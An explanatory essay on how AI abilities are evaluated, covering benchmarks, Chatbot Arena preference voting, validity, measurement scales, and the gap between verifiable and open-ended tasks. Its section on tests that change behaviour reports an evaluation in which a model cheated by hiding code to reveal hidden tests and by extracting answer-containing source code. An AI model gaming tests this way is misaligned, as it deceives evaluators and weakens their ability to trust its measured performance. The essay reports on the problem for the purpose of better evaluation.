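# Evaluating AI abilities that benchmarks miss, and the use of human preference judgments

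## What benchmark scores and preference votes measure

AI evaluation tests how well an AI system does something. Much of it concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers use the results to decide which version of a model to release, and customers use them to decide which model to pay for.

Public comparisons of these models rely on benchmark scores and preference ratings. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. A preference rating is computed from many people's choices between two answers. Both are indirect measures of an ability, meaning what a system can do across a range of situations rather than on any one test. Nobody observes an ability directly. For arithmetic, the gap between score and ability is small enough that most people ignore it. The gap is wide for tact, good writing, sound advice or research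 judgment, because there is no answer key for them.

### The parts of a task benchmark

A task benchmark consists of items, an answer key, a scoring rule and an average. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely cited benchmark from 2020, is a simple example. Its items are thousands of multiple-choice questions across a range of academic subjects, and its key lists the correct letter for each question. A model gets 1 point for each answer that matches the key and 0 otherwise. Its score is the average over all items, so a model with 800 matches on 1,000 questions scores 80%.

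For a programming task, the answer key can be an automatic test instead of a list of letters. The evaluator runs the model's code and checks whether it does the right thing. The computer scientist Lydia Chilton told Communications of the ACM, in *How Do You Measure AI?*, that being able to test code this way makes it much easier to establish which of two models is the better coder.

An average score usually gives every question the same weight, even if some matter more than others. It also hides which questions a model failed, so two models that both score 80% may have failed entirely different ones. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of all the questions the evaluator might have asked, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a one-point lead on such a test is weak evidence that one model is better.

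Fixed tests with known answers became the default method because of their strengths. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) grant in *Chatbot Arena*, a conference paper about the voting site of that name, that such tests are inexpensive and reproducible. Every model gets the same items and is scored by the same rule, and anyone who doubts a score can rerun the test.

A benchmark score depends on the quality of the reference answers. Kathy McKeown, who studies language processing at Columbia University, gave Communications of the ACM an example of bad ones. Researchers often test summarization on XSum, a dataset that pairs articles with reference summaries. They score a model with ROUGE, a formula that counts how many words and phrases its summary shares with the reference. Some XSum references are unfaithful to their articles, so a model can score higher by writing summaries that are unfaithful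 in the same way. Repeating the test will produce the same inflated score.

### Why chatbots outgrew the answer key

Answer keys are harder to write for chatbots, because people ask them to plan a trip, soften an email or explain a diagnosis, and such requests have many good answers. Chiang and colleagues list three shortcomings of fixed tests for such systems. First, the questions are not open-ended, so they miss the back-and-forth of ordinary use. Second, the test sets stay the same for years, and their questions can leak into training data. A model may then score well on a test such as MMLU partly because it was trained on the questions. Third, many complex tasks have no definitive answer, or one that is hard to establish.

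The same researchers sort benchmarks by two features: where the questions come from, and what decides the mark.

| | An answer key or test decides | Human preference decides, or a model's imitation of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM-8K | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| Fresh questions | Codeforces weekly contests | Chatbot Arena |

HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most likely continuation of a passage, and GSM-8K contains school math problems. Codeforces is a site where programmers compete on new problems. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval ask open-ended questions but use GPT-4, an OpenAI model, instead of people to judge the answers. In early 2023, almost no sizable public site collected human preferences on a continuing supply of new questions.

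LMSYS, a research collective that began at the University of California, Berkeley, filled that gap. It had just released its own chatbot, Vicuna, and had used GPT-4 to grade the answers. The group wrote in its launch post that this approach offered no scalable way to keep adding models and updating their ratings. So it put several open models on a website, let visitors chat with two at once, and asked which was better. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the first leaderboard on 3 May 2023, with Vicuna in first place based on votes cast over eight days.

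### The parts of a preference vote

To vote on the site, a visitor writes a prompt of their own. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, with the models' names hidden. The visitor chooses the better answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until they can pick a winner. The names appear only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the names are visible do not count toward the rankings, and Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that revealed a model's identity.

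The choice is a preference judgment. It is also an implicit evaluation, because the voter judges quality without stating the criteria. A conference poster by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, also titled *Chatbot Arena*, shows one vote from start to finish. The visitor asks a question, sees that one answer is based on a misreading of it and that the other is correct and well organized, and clicks "B is better". Those are good reasons, but the click does not record them, so a visitor who liked B for its bullet points would have left the same data.

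Chiang and colleagues did this on purpose. A rubric, a written list of criteria for marking an open-ended answer, only works if the markers apply it in the same way, and they thought that would be difficult to arrange among a large crowd of strangers. Asking which of two answers is better avoids the problem, since nobody has to decide what a 7 out of 10 means. It also lets people weigh considerations that no rubric writer thought of, which can make their judgments better or worse.

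A single vote provides almost no evidence of which model is better, so evaluators pool many votes. The simplest summary is a win rate. In the data up to January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its 2,564 battles against an earlier version of GPT-4, and 90% of its 144 battles against Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model, uses pairwise wins and losses to rate all the systems on a single scale. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every rating would not change how the systems compare.

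Besides lacking an answer key, preference ratings differ from benchmark scores because they compare models that mostly answered different questions from different people, whereas models tested on MMLU all answer the same questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a catalogue page for one set of 128,287 preference comparisons, warns that prompts almost never recur from one pair of models to another. Comparing two models on the voting site therefore relies on random pairing and statistics to even out these differences.

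Voters also judge from fairly short conversations. In the data up to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns and answers averaged 269 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a few paragraphs. A vote reflects how an answer looks to the person who asked, shortly after they read it.

### Arena's names and size

By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The site moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024, and people began calling it LMArena. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said the project was ready to stand on its own. It became a company in the spring of 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Its announcement, *LMArena is now Arena*, said it had outgrown the "LM". Older papers use the earlier names for the same site.

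Text Arena, Arena's leaderboard for everyday chat, listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026, according to Arena (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a rating of 1,527, seven points above the runner-up. The whole platform also ranks systems that make images, video and websites. In June 2026, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, put its totals at more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month, in *$100M in eight months*. The text leaderboard had 6.8 million votes that month, and this smaller figure is the relevant one for judging how much evidence supports a chat rating.

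Arena no longer relies only on votes. Angelopoulos says a newer section, Agent Arena, evaluates whether models complete long tasks and how often they make things up, which is a return to something closer to a scoring rule.

### Reliability and validity

Any measurement, whether it comes from an answer key or from crowd votes, can be judged on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent the results are when the measurement is repeated with different raters or items, or on different occasions. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the ability it is meant to measure.

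A test can be reliable without being valid for a given purpose. Suppose a candidate for a driving licence scores 46 out of 50 on the written theory test on Monday and 45 on another version on Thursday. The test is reliable, and it is probably a valid measure of whether she knows the rules of the road. It is not a valid measure of whether she can drive, since she may never have driven a car, and retaking it would not change that. Calling a benchmark "valid" is therefore imprecise unless one says what it is valid for.

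If her marks instead swung between 20 and 48 from week to week, a single mark would be poor evidence even of what she knew.

Psychologists have long separated several kinds of evidence for validity, and the driving test will serve for each:

- Content validity concerns coverage: a test of driving that never includes a junction or a wet road leaves out part of the ability.
- Construct validity concerns whether a score behaves as the ability should, for instance by rising with practice at the wheel and not with reading speed.
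- Criterion validity concerns whether the score tracks a criterion, an independent outcome such as accidents in the first year of driving.

The standard source is Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). It argues that when no single outcome or agreed list of contents adequately defines a trait, a tester must use many kinds of evidence to show that a test measures it. Tact and research judgment are such traits. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) brought this vocabulary to AI. It argues that computer scientists routinely measure things they cannot observe, and that harm can follow when a measurement does not match what it is meant to measure and nobody checks.

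The 2024 poster names human satisfaction as the ultimate metric. A preference vote comes close to observing directly how satisfied a person is on reading an answer, so the main worries for an evaluator measuring satisfaction are whether the voters and prompts resemble the people and tasks of interest. A vote is only indirect evidence of the quality of advice, and using it to judge quality requires further argument. Chilton's example in Communications of the ACM is a cold email, sent to a stranger in the hope of a reply. A model can write one that looks and sounds right, and a reader comparing two drafts might well prefer it, but neither an answer key nor a vote records whether the stranger replied.

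### An example: choosing an editing adviser

An invented example, with invented figures, illustrates the difficulty. A publisher wants an AI system to advise its writers on their drafts and has narrowed the choice to Model A and Model B.

Suppose an editor builds a task benchmark by planting one fault in each of 200 short passages, such as a change in a character's eye colour, a date that contradicts an earlier one, or a missing verb. An answer key records each fault, and a model gets a mark for each one its comments identify. Model A finds 164 of the 200 faults (82%), and Model B finds 148 (74%).

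The publisher then asks its writers to vote. They submit passages from their own drafts, read two sets of comments without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the more helpful set. They must pick one, so there are no ties. Model B wins 240 of the 400 votes, so the writers prefer it 60% of the time.

The two results are compatible. Model A was better at finding planted faults, which is part of editing, but the benchmark has poor content validity for editing as a whole because no item tests whether a model can judge if the second chapter should be cut, or how to say so to someone who spent a year on it. Model B was better at producing comments that writers liked on first reading. They may have liked its judgment of structure, its polite tone, or that it found less wrong with their work. Because the evaluation was implicit, the votes don't show which of these reasons applied.

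The publisher wants better books, but it has no evidence yet about whether either model helps writers produce them. To get that evidence, it would need a criterion for book quality. For instance, it could have writers revise with one model or the other, then ask an editor to judge the revised drafts without knowing which model each writer used.

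## Whether every valuable ability can be measured

Some people hold that abilities such as creativity, tact and research judgment cannot be accurately measured in numbers, however hard evaluators try. This claim mixes five different difficulties. Experts may recognize good work without being able to state the rule they use. Competent people may disagree about what counts as good. The results of the work may appear only years later. The AI's work may be too advanced for its judges to assess. Measuring may also change the behaviour being measured. Some of these difficulties only make measurement harder, while others limit what any number could mean.

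### Experts who cannot state the rule

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called unstated know-how tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He gave the example of face recognition, since people can pick out a friend among a thousand strangers without knowing how they do it. Similarly, an experienced editor can recognize a dull paragraph without being able to explain how.

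This is a serious problem for anyone writing a rubric, because there is no rule to write down. It is less of a problem for measurement in general, since an evaluator can use an expert's verdicts without knowing the reasons for them. Polanyi's own example, face recognition, turned out to be fairly easy to benchmark. A test needs only photographs labelled with the right names, and software now does well on such tests although nobody ever wrote out the rule.

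A face recognition test has a correct answer, but an editor's verdict on a paragraph can only be compared with what other editors think. Evaluators have still built tests that rely on expert opinion. One of them, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), contains over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Todd (2026) explains in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that experts and a model score the same arguments, and the benchmark compares their scores. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Models do not yet match the experts, but Todd expects them to in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues.

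LMCA tests whether a model can grade arguments, not whether it can write good ones. Still, it shows that tacit knowledge mainly makes an ability more expensive to measure, because without a rule to apply, the evaluator has to pay experts again for every new item.

### Competent people who disagree

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie discussed concepts such as art and democracy, whose proper use sensible people endlessly dispute. People use these concepts to praise something that has several parts, and they disagree because they weigh the parts differently. Neither side is confused, and more evidence does not settle the dispute.

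In AI, intelligence is an obvious candidate for a valuable ability that can't be measured. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points to a long line of work disputing both "intelligence" and "generality", the two ideas that make up artificial general intelligence. Benchmark builders usually get around such disputes by choosing a task and naming it after the ability. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya gives the example of WinoGrande, a well-known test of common sense that only requires a model to work out what a pronoun refers to. Ananya quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who warns that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability.

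Creativity has the same problem. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents attempt two research projects, and both attempts failed. The co-authors could not agree on whether the agents had lacked creativity, shown poor judgment or become stuck on early beliefs. They attributed their disagreement to a lack of consensus about what these terms mean.

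More data would not settle which model is more creative if readers weight originality and coherence differently. Suppose everyone agrees that Model A's stories deserve 8 for originality and 5 for coherence, and that Model B's deserve 5 and 8. A reader who gives originality 60% of the weight and coherence 40% scores A at 6.8 and B at 6.2. A reader who reverses the weights scores A at 6.2 and B at 6.8. The two readers rank the models differently even though they agree on the originality and coherence scores, so a single score cannot, even in principle, settle which model is more creative until someone picks the weights. The evaluator can still report originality and coherence separately, or state whose weights the total uses.

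Much disagreement is ordinary noise, though. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. Some of that disagreement presumably came from haste and fatigue, which would average out with more reviewers. Some probably came from different ideas of good research, and averaging those gives a precise score for a standard that perhaps no reviewer holds.

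### Results that arrive years later

Research judgment includes choosing which problem to work on, and it can take a decade to find out whether the choice was good. It can take just as long to find out whether advice about a career or a marriage was good.

AI models do not stay in use for the years it can take to see whether their advice was good. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If an evaluator followed up on career advice for ten years, the model that gave it would have been out of use for nine. Someone who takes a model's advice also never finds out how life would have gone otherwise. An evaluator can instead give advice from different models to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' average outcomes. This is expensive, and it measures the average benefit of the advice but cannot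 show that any one person was well advised.

When a result is slow to appear, evaluators usually measure an early sign of it instead. Kirgis and colleagues introduced the "shadow evaluation," in which an AI agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade its work. The authors have already spent months on the question, so they know which approaches don't work. Their grade arrives within days, but finding out whether it predicts a paper's eventual influence still requires waiting to see that influence. The delay makes measurement harder but not impossible, provided that somebody eventually checks the early sign against the result.

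### Work that exceeds its judges

Few people can follow the reasoning behind a top chess engine's moves, yet nobody doubts that these engines play better than people, because anyone can check who won. Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability* that the best engines would never lose to a human, however many games they played.

An ability is hard to measure when there is no final result to check and the judge has to assess the work by reading it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a conference reviewer with a few hours may be unable to establish whether an AI-generated finding is correct, new and useful. Advice on a company's strategy is even harder to judge. A judge comparing two answers that are both better than anything the judge could have written may choose the more fluent one.

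Automatic tests can also be too easy to measure a model's full ability. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. More difficult tasks would solve that problem, so the obstacle is the cost of making them. When only a human reader can judge the work, the ability of the available judges limits what can be evaluated. Judges can evaluate more advanced work with help, such as a second model that searches for errors, but then the evaluator needs to know whether that help is reliable. It is still an open question whether this works for every kind of advanced work.

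### Tests that change behaviour

METR (2026) ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The final score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. An ordinary user's request has no hidden tests to find, so at least some of this behaviour occurred only because the model was being tested.

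Developers also respond to tests, and Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Lewis points out that benchmark builders respond in turn by choosing questions that separate the current models from one another. A smooth rise in scores may therefore be partly due to the choice of questions.

Evaluators can still measure an ability when testing changes the behavior being tested. They can allow for this effect by writing new tasks, reading the model's logs, and comparing test results with ordinary use. They have to keep doing so because models and developers keep adapting.

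### What kind of number a score is

Suppose an evaluator has dealt with all of this and announces that Model A is 10% more creative than Model B. Whether that claim means anything depends on the type of scale used to measure creativity. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard types in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946).

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, which don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. Claims such as "twice as much" and "10% more" require a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length and weight do.

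If readers mark stories from 1 to 10, and Model A averages 6.6 while Model B averages 6.0, Model A appears to lead by 10%. If the same readers had the same opinions but used marks from 0 to 9, the averages would be 5.6 and 5.0, and the lead would be 12%.

Averages cause problems even without percentages. Suppose A's two stories get 5 and 5, and B's get 1 and 8. A has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. But if the marks show only order, the step from 5 to 8 could be more than three times the step from 4 to 5. Changing the 8 to a 12 leaves the ranking of the stories the same but gives B the higher average, 6.5 to 5.

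The Australian psychologist Joel Michell raised a more basic objection in *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997). Stevens had defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and Michell thought this far too easy to satisfy. In physics, measuring a length means finding how many units it contains, which makes sense because lengths add up. Two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod, but two mildly creative stories do not add up to one very creative story. Michell argued that psychologists had assumed their attributes were quantities of this kind and built tests without first seeking evidence for that hypothesis.

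The hypothesis is partly testable. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to look for additive structure using only order. Suppose that performance depends only on the sum of a model's ability and a task's easiness. Models P, Q and R have abilities p, q and r, and three tasks have easiness e1, e2 and e3.

- Q does at least as well on task 1 as P does on task 2, so q + e1 ≥ p + e2.
- R does at least as well on task 2 as Q does on task 3, so r + e2 ≥ q + e3.

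Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms common to both sides leaves r + e1 ≥ p + e3, so R must do at least as well on task 1 as P does on task 3. If R reliably does worse, no additive scale fits the results. Passing one such check would be more evidence that ability is a quantity than a set of marks out of ten provides, though it would not prove it.

Even a measure in familiar units can have unequal steps. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a human expert takes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although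 both are tenfold increases. Counting in plain hours also gives strange results. On Cotra's figures, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. Lewis remarks that if hours measured capability directly, that one release would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

So "10% more creative" has no clear meaning as it stands, but some related statements do. For example, "Readers chose A's story in 55% of comparisons" reports a count, which has a true zero. Lewis accepts that the odds of winning such comparisons form a real ratio scale. But a model with twice the odds of being chosen is not necessarily twice as creative.

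### The case that anything can be measured

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike believed that every ability could be measured. "Whatever exists at all exists in some amount," he wrote in 1918. By his reasoning, if one essay is better than another, it must have more of some quality, and a tester who works hard enough can find out how much more.

Thorndike had already tried this on an ability without an answer key. In 1910 he published a scale for children's handwriting, which he built by having judges compare samples and then ordering the samples by merit. A teacher could compare a pupil's page with the samples and find the closest match. The judges never had to say what made handwriting good, so the method worked well even when their knowledge was tacit.

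The fact that some performers are better than others does not show that merit comes in amounts. "Better than" gives only an order, and many abilities may have nothing more. Lewis gives the example of football. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in the playground, but there is no natural unit for measuring the two gaps. Thorndike's dictum does not answer Michell's objection, because it assumes that abilities come in amounts, which is what Michell wanted psychologists to test.

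A more practical reply is that most decisions do not need an amount. Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, argues in *How to Measure Anything* (2007) that a measurement is any observation that reduces uncertainty about a quantity, even if a lot of uncertainty remains. For example, Cotra forecast in January 2026 that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 a few weeks later was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but it still convinced her that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

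Rough measurements can also be reliable enough for some purposes but not others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The data are therefore more reliable for estimating how fast the horizon is growing than for estimating what a given model can do in an afternoon. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a bias the analysis did not test.

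The practical reply works against Michell's objection as long as the question is which of two models is better, because a publisher choosing between Model A and Model B does not need to know by how much. The reply is weaker against contested concepts, where changing the weights given to the criteria changes which model ranks higher.

### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

If these difficulties are real, they might affect what AI systems learn as well as what evaluators can score. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This training is easiest when a program can check the results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

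Their main evidence is the shadow evaluation, a study all three co-authored. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for each of two research questions. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests, and finished with more than half the money unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways.

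Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, but other evidence suggests the same conclusion. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 focus on poorly chosen measures of success. METR (2026) later called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 but limited this finding to verifiable tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

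OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original, more verifiable tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks at an 80% success rate were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

Todd argues the other side. He thinks people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and gives examples of rapid progress on tasks that need judgment. LMCA scores have risen steadily for three years. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a demanding legal benchmark, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Progress also sped up in early 2026 on a test of "research taste", in which models design experiments and score higher if they reach a result with less computing power. Todd concedes that research taste,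 conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, and he puts AI a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. Newsroom America also reports that models rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on METR's evaluation-design task in a year, which gives him some support.

Some of Todd's evidence comes from the more checkable part of an open-ended ability. A test that counts computing power can reward efficient experiments, but it doesn't measure whether the problem was worth working on. A long, messy task can also be easy to check. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into the App Store with one avoidable human intervention, and anyone can see whether the app is in the store.

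The evidence for a gap is fairly strong, but the evidence that it is growing is much weaker. The shadow evaluation took place only once, so it cannot show a trend, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used. Showing that the gap is growing also requires comparing gains on coding tasks with gains on research judgment, and ten more points on one test may not represent the same amount of progress as ten more on another. The number of years AI is behind human experts would be a fairer common unit, but few open-ended abilities have a long enough record to use it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

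### Questions for placing an ability

An evaluator can use the five difficulties as a checklist, which works better for parts of a job than for the whole job. For example, finding a planted date error involves none of these difficulties. The publisher could ask the following questions about the rest of the editing adviser's work.

- Do experts give the same verdict when they work separately? Suppose three editors read 40 manuscripts and say whether the second chapter should go, and all three agree on 33. None of them can state the rule, so a rubric would probably be poor, but their 33 shared verdicts can serve as an answer key.
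- If experts disagree, do they still disagree after hearing each other's reasons? Some editors think tact means candour, and others think it means encouragement. If an hour's discussion leaves them where they started, the publisher should choose a house style or score the two separately. Hiring more editors would not help.
- How long does the real result take, and does anything earlier predict it? Reviews and sales take years. An editor's opinion of a revised draft takes a week, and the publisher can check whether such opinions are worth much by having editors read old drafts of books whose fate is known to the publisher but not to them.
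- Could the judges tell if the adviser were right and they were wrong? If Model A objects that a plot breaks the inheritance law of the 1840s, most editors cannot say. A legal historian can. For a bold change to a novel's structure there may be no such specialist, and the publisher would need to see the revised book.
- Would anyone behave differently without the test? Writers may be kinder about comments in a trial than in the middle of a real deadline, and a model may comment differently on a set of 200 short passages than on a whole book. The publisher can compare the trial with a month of ordinary use. It can also look for contradictions in the advice, an approach that Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrow from economics for answers that have no key.

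## Writing a benchmark or rubric for an ability that is hard to score

To score part of an ability, an evaluator has to define the ability, list the situations it covers, collect tasks, write a scoring rule, try out the test and report how uncertain the scores are. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a precise number that measures the wrong thing, but evaluators can find signs of most mistakes in the data.

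*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark builders had handled these steps. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, and a screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one, and answered the same questions about each. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The review's percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference.

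### Defining the ability

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged almost half of those definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", to be contested. In 61% of the papers the ability had several parts, and Bean and colleagues recommend scoring each part separately.

When a definition combines different qualities, models that score higher on one part can score lower on another, as when the politest models are also the least honest. The data can also show that a test measures something its builder didn't intend. About 21% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model can find the right answer and still be marked wrong for a misplaced bracket. An evaluator who reads the failed answers will notice this quickly.

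The publisher choosing an editing adviser might define tactful comments as ones that leave the writer knowing what is wrong with the draft and willing to fix it. This rules out flattery, because a flattered writer doesn't learn what is wrong. When people can't agree on what a word covers, Bean and colleagues suggest stating what it excludes.

Very broad names cause more trouble. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, examined two benchmarks that researchers had treated as tests of general ability: ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

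ImageNet took its categories almost unchanged from WordNet, a database of English words made for another purpose. About 45% of its photographs came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's builders collected 30 proposals from colleagues and filtered them partly by practical matters such as licences and file formats. Microsoft nevertheless announced in January 2021 that beating the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, was "an important milestone toward general AI".

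Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, and that adding more tasks would not help. They make a strong case against ImageNet and GLUE, whose builders did not choose tasks systematically from a wider set. It is less clear that the conclusion holds for every possible dataset. A pollster can describe millions of voters by questioning a thousand, because the pollster knows who the voters are and can draw names at random. Nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, but an evaluator could list the first drafts that a publisher received last year, draw a random sample, and make a justified claim about how well a model comments on first drafts. The benchmark's name should not imply a broader ability.

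### Listing the situations and collecting tasks

Suppose the publisher handles three genres, sees drafts at two stages, and worries about four kinds of problem, such as a slow opening or an unconvincing character. That makes 24 combinations, so a benchmark of 200 drafts could include about eight of each. An editor who took 200 drafts from the files might get 150 crime novels by established authors. If a model gave cruel feedback to first-time memoirists, its average score would then barely drop. Counting the drafts in each combination reveals the gap before anyone runs a model.

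Benchmark builders often use whatever data is available. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 43% of the benchmarks reused data from existing benchmarks for at least some of their items, 12% relied entirely on readily accessible datasets, and only 17% drew any items at random. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model does with larger numbers.

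The tasks may also differ from what people ask AI to do. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 41% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in an invented conversation. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that practical guidance, looking for information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked the model to change or comment on the user's own text. The two sets of categories overlap, since good editing also takes reasoning, but few of the benchmarks come close to testing the editing people do with ChatGPT.

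Even when a task is realistic, the way evaluators give it to the model can be unrealistic. Most evaluators use an API, a connection meant for programmers, while most consumers use a chatbot app. Transluce, a research organization, studied this difference for its August 2026 evaluation of how models respond to people in a mental health crisis, using access provided by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also used anonymized information about real conversations to make its 50,000 simulated conversations more realistic.

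### What automatic tests leave out

Once the tasks are ready, the evaluator needs a rule for marking the answers. About 81% of the benchmarks in the review used exact matching for at least some items, and 13% used human ratings. For open-ended work, the evaluator can write an automatic test, write a rubric, or have experts compare finished pieces of work, as OpenAI did in its GDPval benchmark of professional tasks.

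In programming, people can review code that has passed an automatic test and see how much the test left out. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed all of the developers' tests, which the agent was not shown, 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

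METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found that none was ready to merge into its project. Four had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers don't decide what goes into those projects.

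A second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), addressed both weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. A model earns a point when its code passes a set of tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told whether a person or an AI had written the code.

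The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections of AI code presumably reflected inconsistency between reviewers. METR therefore treated 68% as the best achievable result. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores (standard error 2.7 points). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for style, but others because the code broke something else or did not solve the reported problem, which the tests were supposed to check.

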